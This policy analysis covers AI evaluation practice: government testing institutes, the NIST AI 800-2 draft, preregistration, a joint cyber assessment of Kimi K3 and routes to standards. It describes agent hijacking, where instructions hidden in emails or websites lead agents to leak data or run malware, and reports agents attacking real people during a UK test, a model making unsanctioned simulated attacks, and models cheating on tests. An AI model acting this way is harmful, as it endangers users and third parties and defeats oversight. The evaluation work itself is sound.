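Some material is dangerous to publish, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons, or a list of successful jailbreaks. The AAIMES Network suggests that evaluators instead explain how they built and checked the dataset, and perhaps publish some made-up examples. They can give the sensitive parts to governments or other trusted evaluators, and tell the developer about the weaknesses it needs to fix. CAISI's account of its biology test falls short of this. Its two sentences describe a private set of "select sensitive biological queries" that measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether its answers are correct. They omit the number of questions, which would help readers without helping attackers.

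Evaluators also keep tasks private to prevent contamination. The Network thinks they have to withhold a large part of a test set to prevent it, because developers can use the released part to generate similar training data. Publishing transcripts also risks contamination, since they usually contain the whole task and sometimes the solution. But this is no reason to withhold individual results. CAISI could number the PortBench tasks and publish which ones each model passed without revealing any code.

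Commercial secrecy affects closed models more than open ones. CAISI tested the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters that the public versions have, which it could do only with the developers' help. It disclosed that it used these special versions, but not what the companies asked for in return. An outside evaluator may also have to sign a confidentiality agreement to test an unreleased model, and the agreement can let the developer read a draft, ask for changes or delay publication.

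Readers usually can't tell when this has happened. *Audit Cards* (2025) analysed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. It proposes a standard statement with six parts:

- who the auditors are;
- what they tested;
- how they tested it;
- what access and resources they had;
- how they protected the integrity of the process;
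- who reviewed the work.

The last two would show whether the developer could change the text. That power matters even if the developer never uses it, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its wording without being asked.

The general arrangements are public, but the detailed terms are less clear. CAISI and UK AISI need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, while METR and Apollo Research get different access from project to project. It therefore helps to check each report for a statement of terms.

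Lack of time also causes gaps in what evaluators publish. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model came out. In that time, staff had to install the model, check the installation, run the tests and write up the results. Preparing hundreds of transcripts for release would have taken longer, because someone has to check them for dangerous content and private tasks. But lack of time doesn't justify leaving out the number of attempts, which the testing software records automatically.

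### Tests that stay unpublished

CAISI appears not to have published reports on most of its tests of American models, so a checklist can't be applied to them. Its assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all evaluate Chinese models and include American ones mainly for comparison.

In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cited several people familiar with the matter who said the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment the following month and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, written with UK AISI, two weeks later. Either the order had exceptions or it took time to have an effect. By November, ABC News was describing CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

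The rules for some government tests are also secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework follows NIST AI 800-2.

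There are good reasons to keep some results from the public. If CAISI finds that an unreleased model can break into a common type of server, it should first tell the developer and the people who defend those servers. But CAISI could publish the test's date, general subject and methods. At present, a company can say that the government tested its model, but customers cannot find out whether the testing consisted of two days of multiple-choice questions or a month of attempted break-ins.

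### Writing the plan before the test

A more detailed report can't fully prevent selective reporting, because the evaluator writes it after seeing the results. Carro and colleagues warn that a factsheet filled in afterwards can make questionable work look respectable. Their protocol, PREP-Eval, extends advance registration to all kinds of AI evaluations. Uplift trials had already adopted the practice from medicine.

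Under PREP-Eval, a team sets its goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan, and registers the plan before running the tests. The team can change the plan, or go back a stage if it finds a mistake, but it has to record and justify each change. The final report can then be checked against the plan. Carro and colleagues try the protocol on six use cases and think it is especially useful for small and medium-sized teams that don't yet have a testing routine.

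A registered plan for the model that was exactly as good as its rival would have listed all 20 benchmarks. The developer could still advertise its eight wins, but anyone could ask about the other twelve. A plan for the GLM-5.2 assessment would have led readers to ask CAISI why it had replaced ARC-AGI-2 and whether every model would get Z.ai's mathematics prompt.

The obvious objection is that models come out too quickly for evaluators to spend time on a plan. A week of planning would have taken almost a third of the 22 days between the release of GLM-5.2 and the date on CAISI's assessment. A week's delay to a major release could cost a developer a great deal of money, and its engineers may still be changing the model a few days before launch.

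Most of a test plan doesn't depend on the model being tested. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks that CAISI used in July were the same as in May, and it didn't change the agent software or token limits for the coding and hacking tests it kept. CAISI could register one plan for the whole suite, including its rules for weighting the benchmarks and calculating the lag behind American models, and add a page for each new model describing what was different. Writing that page would take perhaps an afternoon, and much of the text would go into the final report anyway. A developer could do the same with its standard tests, since it can commit to a list of benchmarks without knowing which version of the model it will release.

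New kinds of test are harder to plan. An evaluator looking for unfamiliar dangers has to follow up surprises, and CAISI discovered some ways of cheating only when it read the transcripts. PREP-Eval allows for this by letting teams change their plans openly. Still, a team that expects to rewrite most of its plan gains little from registering it, and would do better to label the work as exploratory.

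Registering a plan for a benchmark test doesn't prove that the plan came before the results, because benchmarks are so easy to run. While a medical researcher can't secretly complete a five-year trial and then register it, someone with an open-weight model can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and register the "plan" in the morning. A developer can do this with its own model at any time. Registration is therefore most convincing when the evaluator does not have the model yet, which is the normal position of CAISI, UK AISI or METR before a release. If the plan is sensitive, the evaluator could leave a dated copy with one of the other institutes and publish it with the results.

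## Joint work by the US and UK institutes

The US and UK institutes began working together before either had its present name. In April 2024 they agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange expert staff. In November and December 2024 they published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to UK AISI's index of its publications. Since then they have written guidance with eight other members of an international network, studied attacks on agents, and assessed a Chinese model.

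The two institutes can cooperate like this without sharing a method. Each can use its own tests in a joint report, and both can sign the same guidance because it requires little of them.

### From San Diego to a consensus list

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The US institute founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members and several companies in San Diego, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS. After the meeting the group dropped "safety" from its name and the UK became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

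The Network published its points of agreement in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. Evaluators should:

1. decide what a test is for before they build or run it;
2. describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
3. choose between best-case and typical performance, and adjust the model's settings to match;
4. check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short;
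5. describe each evaluation separately, including any elicitation;
6. make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
7. strengthen validity, with uncertainty estimates and realistic scaffolds;
8. consider other languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently there.

Evaluators would probably not object to anything on this list. It contains no numbers or minimum requirements, so signing it committed them to little. Even so, CAISI did not always follow it. The Network calls uncertainty estimates "critical for statistical validity", but three months later CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gave none for individual benchmark scores.

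The two institutes also presented the list differently. The British post refers to trust and a shared understanding of AI systems. CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the office takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests. The CAISI headline also limits the consensus to automated evaluations, a restriction missing from the British version.

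CAISI adds that the consensus reflects many of its own efforts, including the draft of NIST AI 800-2, which came out on 30 January, after the San Diego meeting and before the list. CAISI was presumably writing the draft while it hosted the talks, so both texts probably draw on the same discussions. The list is therefore weak evidence that nine other members examined the American draft and independently reached the same view.

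### What the July document borrows

The Network's best-practice document of July 2026 is more specific. The UK had promised in February to lead the work on it, and the members finished it around the time they met in Seoul in July. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, especially new ones.

The UK coordinated work on the document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but most of the framework comes from the US draft NIST AI 800-2. The document refers readers to the draft about ten times and takes its three principles of protocol design from it. Its two main parts, on choosing evaluations and on running them, follow the first two of the draft's three groups of practices.

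The Network's document has no counterpart to the third group in NIST AI 800-2, on analysis and reporting. The Network puts the interpretation of results outside its scope, and its advice to report uncertainty is one item in a list of debugging problems. The document therefore omits most of points 5 and 6 of the February consensus, on how to write up results. It also omits point 8, as it contains no recommendation about languages or cultures.

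UK AISI's influence is clearest in the part on elicitation. The Network uses that British term instead of "performance optimisation", adopts UK AISI's three-way split of tasks, and refers readers to UK AISI's research on token budgets. It recommends the institute's Inspect software alongside Moonshot, a Singaporean testing tool unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name. It also cites the guide to reading transcripts that staff from the US and UK institutes helped to write.

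Some of the most useful advice is about ordinary software engineering. Evaluators should number the versions of an evaluation, so that 2.0.0 marks a major design change, 1.1.0 a smaller addition and 1.0.1 a bug fix. They should also label each run as debugging, development or final, and record the exact code behind it. With a version number on CAISI's own suite, readers would have known that it had changed between May and July.

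Some of the document's guidance and terminology is still unsettled. Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice and defines it as approving the experiments and a draft report before work on the model starts, but none of the earlier sections instructs evaluators to do this. After two years of meetings, the Network also still uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise, while acknowledging that others often call these a "benchmark" and an "evaluation".

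### Whether agreement is widest where the stakes are lowest

The July document covers question sets that a program or another AI model can mark. It excludes:

- tests of agents;
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- expert assessments of specialised work;
- uplift studies.

These are the tests a government would most want if it feared that a model could help make a weapon or act against its operators. On paper, agreement looks widest where a mistake would do the least harm. A bank choosing a chatbot would find much more of what it needs in the document than a ministry worried about cyberattacks would.

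The members may have avoided the dangerous subjects for reasons other than disagreement. New evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and the methods for testing agents are still changing quickly. In February the Network listed how to test whole AI systems, rather than models, as an open question. Some of the excluded tests are also hard to describe publicly without helping attackers. The boundary between included and excluded tests doesn't match the level of danger exactly, because a set of automatically marked questions about viruses is included.

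Joint work by the US and UK institutes also counts against a simple version of this explanation. They have tested hacking agents together, studied how to read the agents' transcripts and analysed attacks on the agents. The two institutes can evidently cooperate on high-stakes tests, but they and the other members have no agreed text on how to do them.

Three members of the Network have started work on February's five open questions, each writing about one of them, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute covered what evaluators should share. Singapore's institute covered testing whole systems, and recommended using realistic environments and measuring how a system reached a result as well as the result itself. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start with the decision they want to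 inform, ask which findings would change it, and then run cheap tests to see whether a more thorough one is worthwhile.

The two remaining questions are how flexible report templates should be and whether evaluations should start from a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. For instance, an evaluator that tests exploit-writing would have to explain how a given score relates to attacks on hospitals. This adds a lot of work for an office that mainly wants to rank models, but an institute that advises ministers on danger can hardly avoid it.

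The Network's members plan to evaluate agents next. Joint work will be harder there, because the two institutes with the most experience of agents use different token budgets and often different tasks.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and a few days before it planned to publish the weights. They used two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Its highest milestone is running code of the attacker's choice. The Last Ones is UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

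| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model reached the highest milestone | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most capable |

GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and on average reached step 11 of the network attack. An eight-point lead on 41 tasks from one piece of software would not be very convincing by itself, but the two models ranked in the same order on the network test.

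Kimi K3 scored far below the strongest American models on both tests, but it is less clear how far behind this puts it, because the institutes don't name those models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes them only as "top, unnamed US models". They averaged 76% on ExploitBench, while the best score in CAISI's report of 8 July was Mythos Preview's 57%. The difference implies that the institutes tested newer American models or used a different setup.

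Kimi K3 looks much closer to those older models. It was about nine points behind GPT-5.5, released only three months earlier, though the test conditions may have changed in between. In the spring, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, with an average of 22 steps. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten. That difference could easily be due to chance, although Kimi K3's average of 17 steps suggests that it was somewhat weaker. The institutes are correct that Kimi K3 is "significantly below" the latest frontier models, but a reader could infer a longer lag than these figures support.

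A model that reaches the highest milestone on none of the 41 tasks could still have a true success rate as high as about 7% on similar tasks, and someone looking for a single working exploit could try hundreds of targets. The one complete network attack matters for the same reason, even though the other nine attempts must have averaged only about step 15, less than halfway.

The institutes caution that The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, that it does not penalize a model for setting off alerts, and that its designers built in a working attack route. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. This is a narrower claim than saying that the model could break into a typical company.

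The public versions of the American models have system-level safeguards, which were off in these tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the work. An ordinary user might therefore get more hacking help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

The institutes call the assessment preliminary. They ran only a selection of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they do not explain. They used only Kimi K3's ExploitBench results to place it on CAISI's overall cyber scale, which is based on item response theory. The other models had results from more kinds of task. Kimi K3's wider error bar allows for the smaller number of tasks, but it may not allow for a model being unusually good or bad at ExploitBench tasks, as Mythos Preview seemed to be.

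The assessment is a modest example of convergence. It combines UK AISI's network, CAISI's scale and a university's benchmark, but it doesn't use the British method of matching an open model to an earlier closed one. Readers get both institutes' evidence in one place but learn little about whether the institutes would have reached the same result separately. To find out, each institute would have to test the same model without seeing the other's figures.

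### A competition to hijack agents

The institutes have also worked together on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or code file that an agent will read. The agent may then send its user's private data to the attacker or run malicious software. In April 2025 the US institute became a co-judge of UK AISI's red-teaming challenge, according to Gray Swan (2025), the security company that hosted it. The cooperation continued after US AISI became CAISI two months later.

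A later competition focused on hijacking. Participants attacked 13 frontier models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks. Both institutes and several AI developers helped analyse the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

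That headline finding is less informative than it seems. If the attacks were spread evenly, each model faced about 21,000, so even a model that resisted all but one attack in 10,000 would have had an 88% chance of being hijacked at least once. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. CAISI found the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack.

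The analysis also tested whether attacks carried over from one model to another. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations, perhaps because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. An evaluator with little time could therefore collect the attacks that worked on the most robust models and try those first.

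Fixed sets of attacks still go out of date, and CAISI itself says that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do. Publicly known attacks failed against GLM-5.2 in CAISI's July assessment, but that is only mildly reassuring after a competition in which people invented new attacks and broke every target. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and will receive data from the competition, including participants' attack strategies, which it can use in its own tests.

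Competitions are harder to standardise than benchmarks. Participants learn as they go, and a model that attracts the most skilled attackers may look worse than a model they ignore. The institutes can't repeat the same contest with a new model next year, but they can reuse the attacks.

### UK AISI's guidance for developers

The shared documents, NIST AI 800-2 and the Network's document, assume that an evaluator receives a model and tests it, and they barely cover risks during development. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which UK AISI published on its own in October, argues that risks now arise while developers are still building their systems, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. A test just before release comes too late if a model has already caused harm inside the company. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities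 to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the guidance as covering gaps in both training and evaluation.

UK AISI's guidance is voluntary, like NIST's. UK AISI says that it does not want to impose requirements on developers, but hopes to help establish practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The guidance follows a commitment by the Prime Minister in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. UK AISI names the US centre, now called CAISSI, as a partner in its earlier testing and research, but this does not amount to an American endorsement of the guidance.

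UK AISI had recently encountered such risks itself. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents took action against real people during a hacking evaluation. The institute had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened that access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

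The Network's advice concentrates on reading transcripts, which allows a reviewer who finds an attack to correct the score. Live monitoring is an important addition because only someone watching at the time can stop the attack.

### Different missions, different publications

The institutes' stated purposes help to explain why they emphasise different things. UK AISI is a directorate of the British science department and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. In 2024 it said its mission was to equip governments with an empirical understanding of safety (AISI's account of its early lessons). CAISI's work has a more commercial audience. Keller and colleagues write that American companies and consumers rely on NIST's measurements to develop, adopt and benefit from AI.

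The contrast is only partial, because both institutes also serve security agencies. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, much as CAISI works with the National Security Agency.

The two institutes differ more in what they publish. UK AISI's index lists about 40 posts from February to late October 2026, including work on whether models would sabotage safety research, how prompts affect flattery and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. CAISI's research blog lists four posts, on red-teaming, transcripts, measurement science and evaluation. These counts exaggerate the difference, since CAISI publishes its guidance and model assessments elsewhere on NIST's site, but its public programme is still much narrower.

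Unlike CAISI, UK AISI still regularly publishes tests of leading American models, so public government findings on these models usually come from the UK. UK AISI has reported on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and in September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The UK also publishes combined results. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests in areas including cyber security, biology, safeguards and human influence. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report is meant to cut through hype and misinformation. By publishing combined trends, a government can share some of what it learns with the public without disclosing every test, and CAISI could do the same.

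UK AISI's openness depends partly on the companies it writes about. It has no legal power to make them share models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's reliance on early access threatens its way of working. A developer that disliked a report could give the institute less time with its next model, or none. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British regulation. If Parliament granted those powers, UK AISI could test an unreleased model against its developer's wishes, which CAISI cannot do.

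## How voluntary guidance could become a standard

No law requires evaluators to follow CAISI's guidance, so it will become a standard only if they have another reason to use it, such as a contract or an auditor's demand.

### What a de facto standard would look like

Most evaluators would be treating NIST AI 800-2 as a standard if they cited it, changed their methods to fit it, and stood to lose something by ignoring it.

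Citations are the easiest sign of adoption to find but also the weakest, because a developer could cite the draft in a system card and still leave out the number of attempts. The international network of government institutes already cites the draft.

A change of method is better evidence of the guidance's influence, but showing one requires a comparison over time. METR was already asking evaluators to read transcripts in 2024, so their doing so now is weak evidence that the January 2026 draft influenced them. A researcher could pick practices that were rare before the draft, such as publishing results for individual tasks, and count how many system cards include them before and after NIST finalises it. Even a clear rise might have another cause, because European rules include some of the same practices.

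An evaluator that ignores NIST AI 800-2 could lose a contract, a lawsuit or a customer's trust. As of early December 2026, no evaluator appears to have lost any of these for that reason.

One of NIST's earlier voluntary documents came to show all three signs. President Obama ordered a cybersecurity framework in February 2013, and NIST published it a year later. It divides the protection of computer systems into a few broad functions, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, and lists existing technical standards under each. In May 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, and a 2018 Ohio law gave companies that follow it, or a similar framework, a defence against some lawsuits after a data breach.

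Evaluation guidance will probably have a harder time becoming a standard than the Cybersecurity Framework did. A bank and a hospital can both follow the framework without anyone comparing their results, whereas people use AI evaluations mainly to compare models. Almost any business with computers could use the framework, so no single company's refusal mattered much. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each is important enough to negotiate its own terms. The Ohio law also protected companies from lawsuits they already feared, but developers get no similar protection for following NIST AI 800-2.

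### Testing agreements

The US institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* calls "expanded collaborations". Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the three companies agreed to tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none.

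The reported terms concern CAISI's access to models. They don't require developers to follow NIST AI 800-2 in their own tests, so a company can sign an agreement and give CAISI access without changing how it tests its models.

Methods may spread even though the guidance is voluntary. If CAISI gets 60% on a benchmark and the developer gets 75%, engineers on both sides will want to know why, and using the same settings next time is the simplest way to avoid repeating the argument. CAISI may be the one that changes its settings. It based its draft partly on its experience of testing with American companies, and it started running its coding tests without internet access after learning that other evaluators already did.

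The next time CAISI renegotiates with a developer, it could ask for more, such as the developer's own results and the settings used for each test. The developer already has this information, and CAISI would need it to explain any difference between the developer's scores and its own.

### Federal purchasing

The Department of Defense made one NIST document, SP 800-171, compulsory for its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. The document sets requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers, and the department told contractors to comply by the end of 2017. At first, contractors mostly reported their own compliance. After auditors found that some had not met the requirements, the department began to introduce outside assessments.

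CAISI's guidance could become a standard through the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's central purchasing. In early 2026 the two signed a memorandum of understanding to support USAi, a platform on which federal agencies test and use AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes USAi as a "centralized procurement toolbox". MeriTalk reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing under the memorandum. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI will also help develop guidelines for tests before deployment, ways to evaluate how staff use the platform, and tools for measuring performance after deployment. GSA says the aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely.

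This could give CAISI a good deal of influence over which models agencies buy, but it may not change how vendors test. Suppose the agency with the old payroll programs asks CAISI to compare three models. CAISI runs the tests, and the vendors only have to supply the models. The vendors would have to follow the guidance if the contract required them to report their own results in the form that NIST AI 800-2 recommends. The reported terms of the memorandum include no such clause.

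Requirements in government purchasing contracts would cover only some tests and some developers. An agency buying a writing assistant cares about typical performance on office work, so its contract would probably not require tests of whether the model can help with weapons. A developer that finds the conditions too burdensome can also decline the contract.

CAISI can also spread its methods by helping others build benchmarks. Anyone who runs a benchmark adopts its tasks and scoring rule, whether or not they have read any guidance. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) described DualChem, which Scale AI made to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. But agencies should be careful about using it to rank developers, because Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

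### Formal standards bodies

NIST AI 800-2 could also serve as a first draft for a private standards body such as IEEE or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These bodies write standards by consensus among companies, governments and other experts. Under a 1996 law, federal agencies must use such standards instead of writing their own wherever that is practical. If a standard sets requirements, an outside firm can also certify that a company meets them, which is hardly possible with a list of suggestions.

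NIST set up its Zero Drafts project in 2025 to help turn voluntary guidance into standards. Its staff write an early text, collect comments and pass the result to a standards body to finish. They chose testing and evaluation as one of the first topics. NIST has a similar aim for its November 2026 draft on attacks against machine learning systems. NIST (2026) says in its bulletin that the shared vocabulary is "meant to inform other standards and future practice guides".

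The drawback of a formal standard is that ISO commonly takes about three years to produce one. CAISI changed its benchmark suite twice between December 2025 and July 2026, so any list of benchmarks in a formal standard would be out of date by the time ISO published it. A fixed token budget would be just as outdated, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Formal standards suit the parts of evaluation that change slowly, such as the definition of generalized accuracy or the items that every report must contain.

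### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

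1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that hack other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives everyone's reports.

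The signatories first set dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

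The reported terms don't mention CAISI, NIST or any of their guidance, either in the December commitments or in the long passages from the Accord in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The task force is not under NIST. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it.

Companies may hire auditors a month before they have the minimum standards that those auditors will presumably check. NIST is unlikely to supply those standards in time, since NIST AI 800-2 is still a draft. Each company can therefore write its own minimum, and two companies with very different standards could both pass their audits.

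Checking a control is also different from evaluating a model. Suppose a company's rule is to test every new model on a set of hacking tasks and to add safeguards if it solves more than half. The auditor finds from the records that the company ran the test every time and added safeguards whenever the rule required them, so the control is "operating as intended", in the Accord's words. But if the company gave its models too few tokens to finish the longer tasks, a dangerous model could score 30% and be released without safeguards.

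An auditor who wanted to catch this would need a standard for good testing, and NIST AI 800-2, which includes advice on token limits, is an obvious candidate. If the auditor used it, the company would have a practical reason to follow the guidance, since a departure from it might appear in a report to the board. This could happen without a change to the Accord, because an audit firm could name the draft in its contract as one of the criteria it will use.

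The auditors may prefer something else. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord leaves open who is qualified to do assessments, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to look at very little, or review controls it had helped design. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these questions open. She also describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with a private certificate for AI agents and new tests every quarter. Auditors can sell that product now, whereas NIST has no certificate to offer.

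The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set their own standards and best practices. They could adopt NIST AI 800-2 or write something easier to meet. For now, Trump calls the Accord morally binding and has said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the text of the Accord allows for turning its measures into law later, so whatever the companies choose may last.

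The Accord and CAISI's testing agreements also cover different sets of companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but isn't one of the Accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not among the five companies whose testing agreements CAISI had announced by May.

### Classified tests under Executive Order 14409

The government has taken a different approach to hacking ability through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists the order's goals as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and protecting government and private computer systems.

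Under section 3 of the order, a small group of national security officials builds a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, according to *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy research group.

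Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said the government had completed the resulting framework by its August deadline. Developers can decline to take part. The White House has withheld the framework's text.

The threshold and the tasks are kept secret with good reason, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the secrecy also prevents the tests from becoming a standard for anyone else, since outside evaluators such as METR aren't allowed to read the method. The NSA may well be using ideas from NIST AI 800-2, since CAISI chairs a taskforce that includes the NSA.

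The order weakens CAISI's position in the field where its public tests are most detailed. A developer with limited time before a release will probably prioritize the test that can lead to a 30-day review. If the NSA published its general rules on elicitation, repeated attempts and uncertainty, and kept only the tasks and the threshold secret, other evaluators could at least apply the same rules to their own tests.

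### European and state law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, have to show compliance in some other way. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

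For models that could cause large-scale harm, the code requires evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is correct for the conditions of the test, which it won't be if the model has seen the answers. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. Reproducibility means another team can repeat the work and get much the same result. Signatories also generally have to bring in independent external evaluators. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for developers that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

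CAISI has similar aims for NIST AI 800-2, so a developer that satisfies the Commission will already be doing much of what the American draft recommends. This makes American influence hard to detect. If OpenAI starts to publish better error bars in 2027, fear of a European fine will explain the change at least as plausibly as respect for NIST. The code also came out six months before the American draft, so it can't be based on the draft. CAISI will find it difficult to fulfil its mandate to help American standards prevail abroad if the same companies already have to meet a European standard.

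In the United States, California has gone furthest towards making developers explain their tests. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, was enacted without an audit requirement and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors and how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

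That clause may offer NIST's guidance its best chance of gaining legal weight. A developer could comply by explaining how it applies NIST AI 800-2, and would then face legal consequences if the explanation were false. The developer could also say that it uses other practices, since the law requires only a description.

Mandatory audits may come next. In October 2026, News From The States wrote in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries "want" mandatory audits, which suggests that California still had no general requirement in force.

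| Source of rules | Force | Link to NIST AI 800-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Voluntary | CAISI runs the tests; developers have no reported duty to use the guidance |
| CAISI's memorandum with GSA | Agreement between agencies | CAISI helps to write test guidelines; no reported clause binds vendors |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None in the reported terms |
| Executive Order 14409 | Directs agencies; voluntary for developers | None reported; the NSA sets the threshold |
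| August 2026 testing framework | Voluntary | Unknown while the text is secret |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | None; the code is older than the draft |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | None by name, though "national standards" could include it |

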